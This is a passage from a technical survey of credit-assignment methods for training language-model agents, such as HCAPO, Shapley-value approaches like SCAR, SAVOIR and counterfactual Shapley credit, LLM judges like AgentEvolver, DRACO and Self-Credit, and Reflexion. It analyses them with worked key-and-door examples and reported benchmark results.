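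The two later papers, GraphHCA and RELACE, report GRPO scores on WebShop that are higher than HCAPO's own result, so HCAPO's gain there may reflect a weak baseline. On ALFWorld, both papers compare themselves with HCAPO's 91.4%. Against the smoothed version of HCAPO, GraphHCA has no lead and RELACE leads by less than one point.

### Is a prompted probability a true hindsight probability?

HCAPO and RELACE assume that a model shown the outcome will assign roughly the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. A true hindsight probability, averaged over all outcomes, must equal the policy's probability. In the example, the agent picks up the key in every successful run and in one-sixth of failed runs, so the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5, which is the policy's probability. Neither paper reports checking whether its model's probabilities meet this condition.

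RELACE's training records suggest that the prompted scores would fail a related test. Knowing the outcome can only make the agent's past actions easier to guess on average, so true hindsight probabilities should be at least as high, on average, as the policy's. Over the first 50 training steps on WebShop, the actions' scores averaged 0.92 in their original context and 0.28 with the outcome added. The hindsight average rose to 0.79 by the end of the 200 steps but was still below the score in the original context. The scores are per-token averages, not exact probabilities, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

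A likely explanation is that the prompt replaces the agent's task with an instruction to reach the final observation, rather than stating the outcome as a fact about the finished run. The original task and the new instruction can require different actions. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to cool a potato and put it on the dining table. If the last observation mentions only a potato on the table, the new instruction doesn't require cooling it, so that step may get a low score even though the original task requires it.

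Chakrabarti and Indurthi call their scores "practical credit proxies" and say these measure relevance rather than causal contribution. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt containing the outcome differs from those the agent normally receives, and that small models may judge it poorly. Later methods ask a model for a written verdict instead of reading its token probabilities.

### Does the ratio measure causation?

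An exact hindsight ratio has a causal meaning on average. The policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on what the agent has observed, so runs that reach the same situation and then take different actions form a randomized experiment.

The experiment is invalid if a method treats different situations as the same. Suppose a note on the wall sometimes names the right door, and the agent tends to take the detour after reading it. If the method merges the states with and without the note, the detour appears to cause success. GraphHCA merges identical environment states, but its agent also remembers the two most recent steps, which may include such a note. RELACE groups observations whose text is at least 95% similar.

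Even an exact ratio can give the wrong credit for a particular run. Suppose the door is unlocked in a tenth of all runs. The key still gets a credit of 0.45 in every successful run that includes it. That is the correct average, but the key contributed nothing in the runs where the door was unlocked. Zhang makes the same point about HCAPO, that knowing the outcome doesn't by itself separate luck from causal contribution.

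*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) compares credit methods against a list of desirable causal properties. According to the paper, COCOA gives no credit to actions without a causal effect, but it can also give none to actions that had one, and its credits need not add up to the return. The task with red and blue keys shows how COCOA can miss a cause. If the agent chooses both key and door at random, half of successful runs include the red key, the same share as among all runs, so the key's ratio is 1 and it gets no credit. This is correct relative to the policy's average choice, because neither key is better before the agent has chosen a door. But in a run where the agent took the red key and opened the red door, taking the blue key instead would have led to failure.

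## Credit as a fair share in a cooperative game

In the task with matching colours, success depends on the combination of key and door. Cooperative game theory studies results like this, which contributors can only achieve together. Applied to credit assignment, it treats the steps of a run as players and divides the outcome among them.

### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives a value to every group of players, or coalition. If the players are the steps of a run, v(S) can be the expected score when the agent keeps the steps in coalition S and samples every other choice from its policy. In the successful run of the key-and-door task, the detour never changes the score, so four values of v are enough.

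| Steps kept | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither key nor door | 0.4 |
| Key | 0.8 |
| Right door | 0.5 |
| Key and right door | 1.0 |

A player's marginal contribution is the change in value when it joins a coalition. The key adds 0.4 if it joins before the door (from 0.4 to 0.8) and 0.5 if it joins afterwards (from 0.5 to 1). The Shapley value averages these contributions over all orders in which the players could join:

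$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all T steps, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S join before step i. The key joins before the door in half of all orders, so each gets the average of its two possible contributions. The key adds 0.4 or 0.5 and gets 0.45, and the door adds 0.1 or 0.2 and gets 0.15. The detour gets 0. The credits sum to 0.6, the difference between the score of 1 and the expected 0.4.

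If the agent picks up the key but opens the wrong door, the run fails. Picking up the key still gets a credit of +0.2, and opening the wrong door gets −0.6.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference in value between the full coalition and the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
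- Null player: a player that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each player's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that the same four axioms still lead to the Shapley value when a rule may also depend on other ways of reaching the same result. It calls additivity harder to defend than efficiency or the null-player axiom. The axioms determine how to divide the total once v is known, but not how to choose v.

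### Steps that depend on each other

Leave-one-out requires less computation than the Shapley value and credits each step with the value lost when only that step is removed. The table compares these two rules with a third, which adds the steps in the order they happened.

| Step | Order of time | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Takes the detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
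| Opens the right door | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Leave-one-out overshoots because it counts the joint effect of the key and the door twice. On their own, the key adds 0.4 and the door adds 0.1. Together they add 0.6, which is 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects, and that extra 0.1 disappears if either is missing. Leave-one-out credits the full 0.1 to both steps, while the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

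Crediting each step by how much the outcome changes without it makes the opposite error when steps can replace each other. If the agent picks up two identical keys, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, call this "mutual masking". The players in their game are whole solutions to a maths problem, and they use the Shapley value because it divides the value of a line of reasoning equally among the solutions that share it.

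Adding steps in order of time gives the true advantages, 0.4, 0 and 0.2. RUDDER's ideal rewards also follow this order, apart from the starting value of 0.4. According to Doron-Arad and Mossel, chronological credit satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, so it differs from the Shapley value in lacking symmetry. The difference is largest when the colours must match and the agent chooses at random. Chronological credit then gives the whole gain of 0.5 to the door, because the key alone doesn't change the chance of success, while the Shapley value gives 0.25 each to the key and the door.

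### SCAR: parts of a text as players

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to train language models on a reward model's scores. The players are parts of a response: tokens in short responses, phrases in medium ones and sentences in long ones. The method finds a coalition's value by keeping its parts in place, filling the gaps with blanks and scoring the result with the reward model. It then gives each part's Shapley value as a reward at the point where the part ends.

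Trying every combination of N parts would take 2^N scores, so the method uses Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players that belong to groups. To find the share of a word in a noun phrase, it tries different combinations of words within that phrase but includes or leaves out each of the other phrases as a whole. The number of scores then grows with the square of N.

The table shows the average reward on test data, averaged over five training runs.

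| Task | Score at the end | Equal split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

SCAR beat the equal split on all three tasks, so its gains don't come only from spreading the reward. Language-model judges preferred its summaries to those of ABC, the attention-based method, in 60.3% of comparisons, and its responses to instructions in 54.9%. SCAR gained less reward per hour of computing than ABC when the players were tokens and more when they were phrases, though the phrase comparison used one training run per method.

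SCAR can give positive credit to some parts of a response and negative credit to others, which ABC cannot do. In one generated film review, SCAR penalized much of a phrase about scenes being "disturbing to sit through" and rewarded the praise that followed.

Like RED, SCAR depends on meaningful scores for partial texts, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They write that the language model would ideally fill each gap with new text, and v would be the average score, but they use blanks as a practical approximation. The method also doesn't suit tasks where a program checks only the final answer, as in mathematics.

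SCAR's credit measures how the reward model's score changes when words are missing from a response. Zhang lists SCAR among counterfactual methods, but it never generates an alternative response, so its credit doesn't show what the language model would have written instead.

### SAVOIR: utterances in a conversation

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates the alternatives. Its agents role-play negotiations and other social situations in SOTOPIA, a test environment where each side has a private goal. The players are the agent's utterances. To value a coalition, the method builds a history that contains only the coalition's utterances and the partner's replies to them. Two language models then continue the conversation from that history to its end twice, and v is the average score of the two outcomes.

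This v measures what the agent can still achieve from a given history. In the paper's example, one utterance adds 1.2 when it joins first, 0.8 or 1.0 when it joins second, and 0.6 when it joins last. The average over the six possible orders is 0.9.

SAVOIR evaluates at most 200 coalitions per conversation and estimates the Shapley values by weighted regression. It favours very small and very large coalitions because these show most clearly what a single utterance adds. For 16 utterances, the paper's formula gives 194 coalitions and therefore 388 simulated conversations, although its computation estimate uses 98 and 196. SAVOIR does this once, before reinforcement learning, and trains a reward model to predict the resulting credit. That model then supplies the rewards during reinforcement learning.

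Before that, SAVOIR rescales the credits in each conversation to run from 0 to 10, which discards their total and their zero point. In a worked example, four utterances with Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 get 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The fourth utterance gets the lowest possible score even though it helped.

SAVOIR scored 7.18 out of 10 for reaching its goal on 14 hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner. A method that asks a language model to divide the outcome scored 6.68. A version that used simulated conversations without Shapley values scored 6.89, which suggests that looking ahead helped.

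The reverse test kept the Shapley formula but used the final outcome as the value of a coalition, and it scored 6.96. This result is hard to interpret because the test, as described, gives every coalition the same value, so the formula cannot distinguish one utterance from another.

Human annotators judged SAVOIR's credit fairer in 67.1% of comparisons and the competing method's fairer in 15.7%. These ratings measure agreement with human judgement, not whether changing an utterance would have changed the outcome.

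### Sharing one outcome among several agents

The players can also be agents that work together. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, in which one language model acts as both the planner and the workers that carry out its subtasks. SHARP masks one worker's part of the run and checks whether the answer is still correct. The worker's credit is the difference in correctness between the full run and the masked one. The planner's credit is a multiple of the workers' average credit, with negative values counted as zero.

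The paper presents this as an approximation of the Shapley value, but the formula is leave-one-out. If a correct answer needs two workers, each gets the full credit of 1. If both find the same fact, each gets 0.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, SHARP answered 50.76% of questions correctly on MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts. Accuracy was 47.00% when training used no individual credit, 47.60% when it credited only the planner, and 48.00% when it credited only the workers. After training with SHARP, 12.96% of worker calls had positive credit. Some of the others may have been duplicates, which leave-one-out can't distinguish from useless calls.

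Individual shares can also give agents the wrong incentive. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes Shapley shares as rewards and argues that agents wouldn't gain from sabotage, because it shrinks the total. Doron-Arad and Mossel proved that fair shares can still give an agent more for a worse result. Suppose a planner can either write an answer worth 0.1 by itself or use a worker's answer worth 1 without adding anything. The planner's fair share is 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second. SHARP counters this incentive by also giving every agent the final score.

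### Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment

The most complete application to the steps of a run is *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, by Li, Lee and Bareinboim. Their method records a run, selects some of its steps for replacement and simulates the run again from the same starting state. At each step, it follows these rules:

1. If the step is one to replace, draw an action from a default policy.
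2. If not, and the state matches the recorded one, repeat the recorded action.
3. If the state differs, draw an action from the agent's current policy.
4. If state and action both match the record, repeat the environment's recorded response. Otherwise, draw a new one.

The recorded score minus the new score measures what the replaced steps contributed together. During training, the default policy is the agent's current policy. In the successful key-and-door run, these rules give the same shares as before (0.45, 0 and 0.15) as long as the state doesn't record the detour.

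The third rule matters when the key and door colours must match. If the agent took the red key and opened the red door, then in a replay with the blue key it chooses a door again instead of being forced to open the red one, and it succeeds half the time. This lowers the key's share from 0.25 to 0.125 and raises the door's to 0.375.

#### The four criteria

The paper sets four criteria for causal credit:

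- Admissibility: an action with no effect on the outcome gets no credit.
- Power: an action with an effect gets some credit.
- Normality: for the same effect, credit is greater if the alternative that reveals the effect is more probable under the default policy.
- Effect scaling: with the same default policy, a larger effect earns more credit.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim state that their method satisfies all four, but in their proof of the second they overlook that positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose three doors give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the default is to pick one at random. The middle door gets no credit because its reward equals the average, even though picking either of the other doors would have changed the reward.

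No earlier method the paper grades meets all four criteria and also has credits that add up. RUDDER meets only the requirement that credits add up. The grades are weak evidence of which method trains better agents, because the criteria come from the same framework as the new method.

#### Does it preserve the optimal policy?

According to the paper's main theorem, replacing the original rewards with Shapley shares leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The shares in a run add up to its score minus the score of a replay in which the default policy chose every action. If the default policy is fixed, the replay's average score is constant, so the policy with the most credit on average also has the highest average score.

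In training, however, the default is the agent's own policy. The average total credit is then zero for every policy, so maximizing it can't identify the best one. The proof assumes that changing the policy doesn't affect the replay's average score, which is true only if the default policy stays frozen during each update.

Even with a frozen default, an early step's share depends on what happens later, and this can distort the update for a later step. Picking up the key earns 0.45 if the right door follows and 0.2 if the wrong one does. The paper's training method, a version of PPO, credits an action with the rewards from that step onwards. At the door, this leaves 0.15 for the right choice and −0.6 for the wrong one, a difference of 0.75 instead of the true 1. The missing 0.25 is in the share for picking up the key, which happened earlier. The agent still learns to open the right door, but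 the update is three-quarters of its proper size. SCAR has the same problem, because its rewards for early parts of a response depend on the later parts.

#### Skill and luck

The paper's main test gives the agent a choice between two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action decides whether it scores 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the score. Li, Lee and Bareinboim argue that the first action deserves more credit in a successful skill run than in a luck run, and that the last action deserves none in a luck run. They report that every earlier method they tested got at least one of these wrong.

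For an agent that acts at random, the Shapley value gives the first action 0.125 and the last action 0.375 in a successful skill run. In a luck run, the last action gets nothing, and the first gets +0.25 or −0.25 depending on the coin, which averages to zero. The claimed ranking holds only on average, since the first action gets more credit after a lucky toss than after a successful skill run.

Under this policy, both branches succeed half the time, so neither first action is better on average. The advantage is therefore zero for both, though the paper counts this as an error. The Shapley value of choosing skill is positive only because a good last action followed. If a bad one follows, the value is −0.125, so its average is also zero.

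The test also depends on when the coin is tossed. The fourth rule draws a new response whenever the action differs from the recorded one. If the toss came after the last action, that action would get credit for good luck and blame for bad luck, though the credit and blame would cancel on average.

In training, several older methods matched or beat the new method on a noise-free version of the task with 100 steps. With random noise in every reward, the new method succeeded most often. In another task, where only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, it succeeded in every run, while PPO succeeded in about 5%. It needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO and about half as many simulated steps.

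The third task required up to 25 correct actions in a row and offered smaller rewards for tempting shortcuts. Only the new method scaled beyond 10 steps, and only when it also replayed important past runs more often. It used 16 simulated runs for each real one, so it reduced the number of real runs but not the total amount of simulation. All these environments have few enough states to list in a table, and the method needs a simulator it can reset.

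### What takes the place of a missing step

Shares depend heavily on the default action. Li, Lee and Bareinboim show this with a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. When the default is to act randomly, nearly every step gets similar credit, because the agent needs all of them. When the default policy heads for the goal but ignores walls, picking up the key and opening the door still get credit, but the steps after the door get almost none, since that policy would have taken them anyway.

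A deeper objection is that the parts of a run depend on each other and on their order. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the same components can have different effects in a different order. Removing one component also changes the context for every later one. For example, if an agent never searched for a file, it can't edit that file in its next step.

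One reply is to let the rest of the run adapt. Yang and colleagues propose replaying a run until the removed agent's first turn, then having a default policy act in its place while the remaining agents write new messages. They haven't tested the idea. The replay rules of Li, Lee and Bareinboim also let later actions change, but repeat a recorded action only if the state is exactly the same.

That condition is a problem for language-model agents, whose context usually contains the whole history. If the state in the key-and-door task also recorded the detour, skipping it would put the agent in a new state, where it would have to choose a door again. The detour would then earn about 0.04 in the successful run because the new choice might be wrong. This error averages out over many runs but adds noise. In a long conversation, changing a single message could prevent the replay from repeating any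 later step.

### A million coalitions

An exact calculation for T steps requires a value for each of the 2^T coalitions. For 20 steps, that is 1,048,576 values, and each may require several runs of the agent. Owen values reduce the number of coalitions by grouping players, and SAVOIR samples coalitions. Causal Agent Replay, a tool for rerunning agents after changing a step, includes a Shapley estimator.

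Li, Lee and Bareinboim use each simulated run to update the credit of every step at once, so one extra run per episode can be enough, although the estimates are then noisy. In the task with 25 correct actions, random replacements almost always break the chain, so most simulated runs score zero and give little information about any single step.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu avoid reruns by having a language model read the recorded run and trace which earlier statements supported the final answer. From these links, their method works out which groups of agents would have been sufficient and calculates Shapley values. In a medical question-answering task with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than trying every coalition, and the two approaches produced largely similar rankings (a rank correlation of 0.81). However, the results depend on how accurately the language model traces the links.

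## Language models as judges of finished runs

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu used a language model to trace links within a run. A more direct method is a hindsight judge, a language model that reads the finished run and identifies the steps that helped or harmed the outcome.

The argument for using a language model as the judge is that it can find mistakes by reading the log of a single run, as a person can. Suppose an agent should approve payment requests only from the user's coworkers, and at turn 12 it approves one from a stranger. Anyone who understands the task can find that mistake in the log. A critic would need many returns to learn how much such an approval lowers the expected return. GiGPO and GraphHCA would need other runs that passed through the same state, and most Shapley methods would need reruns. A language model already has the concept of a coworker, so it needs neither a trained critic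 nor extra runs. It can also judge situations that no earlier run reached, and tasks without a reference answer, where IGPO doesn't work.

### From a verdict to an advantage

The judge's prompt contains the task and the numbered steps, each with the agent's action and the environment's response. Some designs also include the final score, while others withhold it so that the judge has to rate the steps on their merits.

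The judge then answers a question about the steps, usually in a coarse form such as a label for each step or a list of step numbers. Finer scores would need careful calibration across tasks. (HCAPO also shows a model the outcome, but it uses token probabilities instead of a written answer.) Finally, a program turns the answers into numbers and combines them with an advantage for the whole run, which can distort a correct verdict.

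### AgentEvolver: a label for every step

Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentEvolver*, use the large model Qwen-Max as the judge. In one call, it reads the task, all the steps and the final score. For each step, it writes a short analysis followed by the label "good" or "bad". The meaning of the labels depends on the score:

- If the score is positive, a step is good if it contributed to the solution and bad if it was irrelevant, neutral or harmful.
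- If the score is zero or negative, a step is good only if it corrected or mitigated an error. A step that introduced, spread or failed to fix an error is bad.

A good step counts as +1 and a bad one as −1. The method standardizes these values using the mean and standard deviation of the runs' average labels, so long runs don't dominate. It standardizes the final scores separately, which keeps the scale of one signal from swamping the other. The reward for step t and its advantage are then

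$$r_t = \alpha\,\hat\ell_t + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\,\hat R, \qquad A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k$$

Here ℓ̂ is the standardized label, R̂ is the standardized score, which arrives at the last step, and α sets the weight of the labels. (The paper's experimental settings differ slightly: they standardize over single steps and also allow 0 for a bad step.)

The table applies the formula to two runs of the key-and-door task, one ending at the right door and one at the wrong door. It assumes that the judge follows its rules exactly and that α is 0.2.

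| Step | Label in the successful run | Advantage | Label in the failed run | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | good | +1.6 | bad | −1.6 |
| Takes the detour | bad | +1.2 | bad | −1.4 |
| Opens a door | good | +1.4 | bad | −1.2 |

In the failed run, picking up the key gets the most blame and the wrong door gets the least. The rules don't allow a good label for picking up the key because it didn't repair an error. Each step's advantage also includes the rewards of all later steps, so the first step in a series of bad labels gets the largest penalty.

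This does less harm than it seems. A failed run in which the agent left the key behind would get the same labels, so the labels don't favour leaving it. But the labels in failed runs carry almost no information about which choice was better, and the useful distinctions come from successful runs.

The label rewards also add up over a run. In the example, each good label adds 0.4, and the standardized scores of success and failure differ by 2, so five more good labels are worth as much as success. The strict rule for failed runs limits the incentive to collect labels instead of succeeding, because a failing agent can earn few good labels.

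Zhai and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps, and on BFCL v3, a test of tool use over several turns. Adding the labels to GRPO raised the average success rate from 36.1% to 41.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model and from 52.3% to 56.4% with a 14-billion-parameter model. The agents trained on tasks invented by a language model, and another language model used a reference solution to produce the judge's "final score" for each run.

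### DRACO: criteria first, then steps

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, withhold the outcome altogether. Their method is meant for tasks where no program can check success, so the judge has to supply the reward as well as the credit. For each group of six runs, the judge, GPT-5.4, works in five stages:

1. It reads the task and writes up to 15 pass-or-fail criteria.
2. It reads each run and adds up to ten criteria, aimed at what that run got wrong.
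3. It merges all the proposals into one list of at most 24.
4. It marks each run on every criterion as pass, fail or not applicable.
5. It names the steps that were responsible for each verdict.

One task was to follow the artists of all indie songs in the user's playlists. Its criteria included using only the user's own playlists and removing duplicate artists. A program then drops every criterion that no run failed. If a run passes p of the remaining criteria and fails f, its reward is (p − f)/(p + f), which GRPO turns into an advantage A.

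In the fifth stage, a step counts as responsible if removing or changing it would have altered the verdict. The judge decides this from the record alone, without actually removing or changing any step. It must cite at least one step for every pass or fail, because a verdict with no cited step would have no effect on the credit.

The quality Q_j of a step is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it. A step without citations gets the average quality of the cited steps. The method then divides the run's advantage:

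$$a_j = A\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if } A \ge 0\\ 1-Q_j & \text{if } A<0\end{cases}$$

N is the number of tokens in all the steps, and n_j is the number in step j. Good steps get most of the credit in a good run, and bad steps get most of the blame in a bad one. A step's total influence depends on its quality, not its length. The whole run has the same total influence as under GRPO, so adding approved steps brings no extra reward.

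Suppose the three steps of the failed key-and-door run are equally long and the run's advantage is −1. The key step passes its criterion, the door step fails its criterion, and no verdict cites the detour. The key then receives 0, the detour −1 and the door −2. This is much better than AgentEvolver's result, but the key still gets no positive credit, because a step's credit can't have the opposite sign to the run's advantage. In a successful run where every criterion passes, all three steps receive +1, including the useless detour.

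Such unanimous verdicts are common. Over all of training, the method had nothing to redistribute in 48.1% of runs. There is also little evidence for each step, as the median step has one citation. In one logged run, two early steps got three times the influence of the worst steps because of a single pass, whose citation covered six of the seven steps.

On 168 AppWorld tasks, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 69.4% before training and 85.3% after training with DRACO. GRPO reached 80.0% using the true success signal, which DRACO never used. A version of DRACO without step credit reached 82.1%, so most of the gain came from the criteria. With a fixed list of 21 criteria, step credit added only 0.8 points, and on a harder set of tasks it lowered the success rate by 1.1 points. The fixed list soon became too easy, so in the last quarter of training about nine in ten runs had nothing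 to redistribute.

Gandhi and colleagues repeated the tests of their trained agents but not the training, so the 3.2-point gain from step credit may partly reflect chance. They also acknowledge that better results don't establish that the credit went to the right steps.

### Self-Credit: the agent cites its own turns

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has a search agent identify its own decisive turns, without an outside judge. The agent already writes a summary whenever its context grows too long, then continues from the summary alone. The method requires it to end each summary by citing the numbers of the turns whose findings were decisive, usually two to five. It also requests a summary after the final answer, so that late turns can be cited too. The agent never sees its score. If it leaves out the citations, the whole run scores 0.

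An agent could cite everything, or cite turns that merely look important. Self-Credit therefore compares the citations across 16 runs of the same question. Two searches match if they returned largely the same documents, and two page visits match if they opened the same document. The advantage of a cited turn is the run's GRPO advantage times a weight:

$$\hat A_t = w_t\,\hat A$$

The table gives the weights. The counts include the run itself.

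| Run | Runs that cite a matching turn | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | Two or more successful, none failed | 2.5 |
| Successful | At least one failed | 1 |
| Successful | Any other case | 1.5 |
| Failed | Two or more failed, none successful | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| Failed | Any other case | 1 |

Uncited turns keep a weight of 1. In successful runs, the summaries and the final answer count as cited automatically.

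The second row guards against the same bias as with attention weights, where the useless detour earns credit on average if its weight is higher in successful runs than in failed ones. The bias disappears only if the agent cites the detour as readily in failed runs as in successful ones, so that the detour's weight returns to 1 everywhere. This is a good reason to hide the score.

The same rule can remove extra credit from a step that mattered. Picking up the key is necessary for success, but some agents that pick it up then open the wrong door. If even one of those agents cites the key, the key's weight drops to 1 in every successful run. The method assumes that turns contribute independently, which Yin and colleagues call an approximation.

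BrowseComp-Plus tests agents on difficult questions that they answer by searching a fixed collection of documents. With Self-Credit, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 40.6% correctly, 8.5 percentage points more than with the strongest rival methods, and the 32-billion-parameter model answered 47.0%, 5.6 points more. With GRPO, they scored 27.7% and 33.3%. These are averages over three seeds, but the test has only 83 questions, so one question is worth 1.2 points.

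The ablations show how much depends on the comparison between runs.

| Version | 32 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| No comparison between runs | 41.0% | 28.9% |
| No penalty for repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |
| No reduction when both outcomes cite a turn | 41.0% | 31.3% |
| Comparison applied to all turns | 42.2% | 27.7% |
| Random turns instead of cited ones | 38.6% | 32.5% |

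Removing only the penalty for repeated failures did more damage than removing the whole comparison, probably because the remaining weights strengthen credit in successful runs by up to 2.5 times while nothing strengthens blame. The smaller model trained this way searched too much and didn't learn to commit to an answer.

Replacing the agent's own citations with random ones also lowered the results of both models by about eight points. But the smaller model did better with random citations and the comparison than with its own citations and no comparison.

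### TRCA: rules for each change of state

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only before training. The model writes 15 true-or-false rules for each benchmark. Each rule applies to a single transition, meaning the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. Five rules detect new evidence, such as the location of a needed object, five detect progress, such as picking that object up, and five detect invalid actions. Ordinary code then fills in each task's details and applies the rules to every step.

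The step reward has two parts. The first, weighted 0.2, gives credit for every evidence or progress rule the step satisfies and subtracts credit for invalid actions. The second, weighted 0.8, gives credit for a rule only the first time it is satisfied in a run. An agent that repeats a useful observation therefore earns only the smaller part again. The method adds the final score, discounts later rewards by 5% per step, and compares the totals of steps taken from similar states. It then adds GRPO's advantage.

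Zhang and colleagues designed the method for early training, when successes are rare. In their sample from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% of runs failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success at all. Yet human annotators and a language-model judge found useful signals, such as validity or some progress, in 72.2% of the actions in failed runs.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA succeeded in 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks, ahead of HCAPO without smoothing on both. GraphGPO reached 93.3% and 80.3%, and TRCA's lead over it on ALFWorld is within the variation between training runs.

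TRCA judges transitions without reading the rest of the run, so it loses much of the advantage of hindsight. It can detect that the agent picked up a required object, but not that a plausible choice at turn 3 caused a failure at turn 40. It also needs an environment whose states ordinary code can interpret.

### Failures, bad luck and omissions

The designs differ most when a run fails. AgentEvolver labels even a sensible step bad unless it repaired something. DRACO can reduce the penalty for such a step to zero, while Self-Credit keeps the penalty at least as large as GRPO's. Only TRCA rewards the step directly, although the negative advantage of the whole run may outweigh that reward.

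When every run in a group fails, Self-Credit learns nothing, because it multiplies an advantage of zero. AgentEvolver can then learn only from steps that repaired errors. DRACO and TRCA can still distinguish better runs from worse ones.

Sometimes a run fails even though no step is at fault, such as when the agent makes every choice correctly but a server error ends the run. AgentEvolver's judge has no neutral label, so under its rules every step is bad. Self-Credit also blames every turn, because the score is 0. DRACO handles this case best because its reward depends on the agent's conduct, so a blameless run can earn the full reward. If the run still falls below the group's average, DRACO has no failed verdicts to use in assigning blame, and it reverts to plain GRPO. Under TRCA, the useful steps keep their rewards, and the blame comes only from the final score.

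Omissions are harder to assign to a step, because the mistake isn't in the record. Suppose an agent never checks the second page of a list. AgentEvolver's rules allow a bad label for any step that "failed to fix an error", which could apply to every step after the first page. DRACO's judge must choose the step where the omission mattered most, or the last step by which the agent should have acted. This puts the blame on one step, but the choice may be arbitrary if the agent had ten equally good opportunities to check the page.

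Self-Credit and TRCA have no way to mark a missing action. They handle omissions indirectly, by giving more credit to runs in which the agent checked the second page. This requires at least one such run in the group. Blaming a recorded step makes that action less likely but doesn't show the agent which action was missing.

### What a judgement costs

AgentEvolver needs one judge call per run. DRACO needs about 20 calls for six runs. Its judge cost $1,607 over 100 training steps of 96 runs each, or about 17 cents per run. At the paper's reference prices, one test run of the trained agent cost about 5 cents, so judging a run cost roughly three times as much as producing it. Self-Credit adds citations to summaries that the agent already writes, plus one more summary per run. TRCA makes one call per benchmark and none during training.

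Gandhi and colleagues also let the agent judge its own runs, which cut the cost to $316, or about 3 cents per run. AppWorld success fell from 85.3% to 81.1%, which was still slightly above GRPO with the true success signal. In a separate check with a simpler version of this judge, the agent passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. It became more lenient during training, and wrongly granted passes rose from 22.1% in the first quarter to 34.9% in the last.

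## Credit given in words: reflection and written lessons

AgentEvolver trains on its judge's labels and discards the written analysis. In other methods, the agent or a second model writes down where a run went wrong and what to do instead, and the agent uses that text in later attempts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by when the language takes effect. The language can define the task, guide an agent whose weights stay fixed, or change the weights through training.

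### Reflexion: act, reflect, retry

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced the best-known version. It works in a loop:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. Depending on the task, it compares the answer with a reference, runs tests that the agent wrote, or applies a simple rule. In ALFWorld, for example, an attempt fails if it takes more than 30 actions.
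3. After a failure, a language model reads the run, the result and any earlier reflections, then writes a new reflection.
4. The reflection goes into a memory that holds the last one to three.
5. The environment resets, and the agent retries the same task with these reflections in its prompt.

With GPT-3, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 rounds. This was striking in 2023, but trained agents with 7 billion parameters now reach similar rates in a single attempt.

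In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it again took the mug first and succeeded. The useful part of the reflection was therefore the lamp's location, and the advice about the order was wrong, or at least unnecessary.

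### What a sentence conveys and what it leaves out

In the failed run, the agent picks up the key, takes the detour and opens the wrong door. Suppose the doors face north and south, and a sign in the hallway points south. A good reflection would be: "Taking the key was right, but I ignored the sign and opened the north door. Next time, take the key and open the south door."

This reflection identifies the step, the replacement and the reason. Unlike GRPO, it does not penalize the key. A credit of −0.8 for the north door also identifies the step. With only two doors, it implies the replacement too, but with ten, it would not show which of the other nine to choose. Unlike credit for recorded steps, a reflection can also name an action the agent did not take, such as reading the sign.

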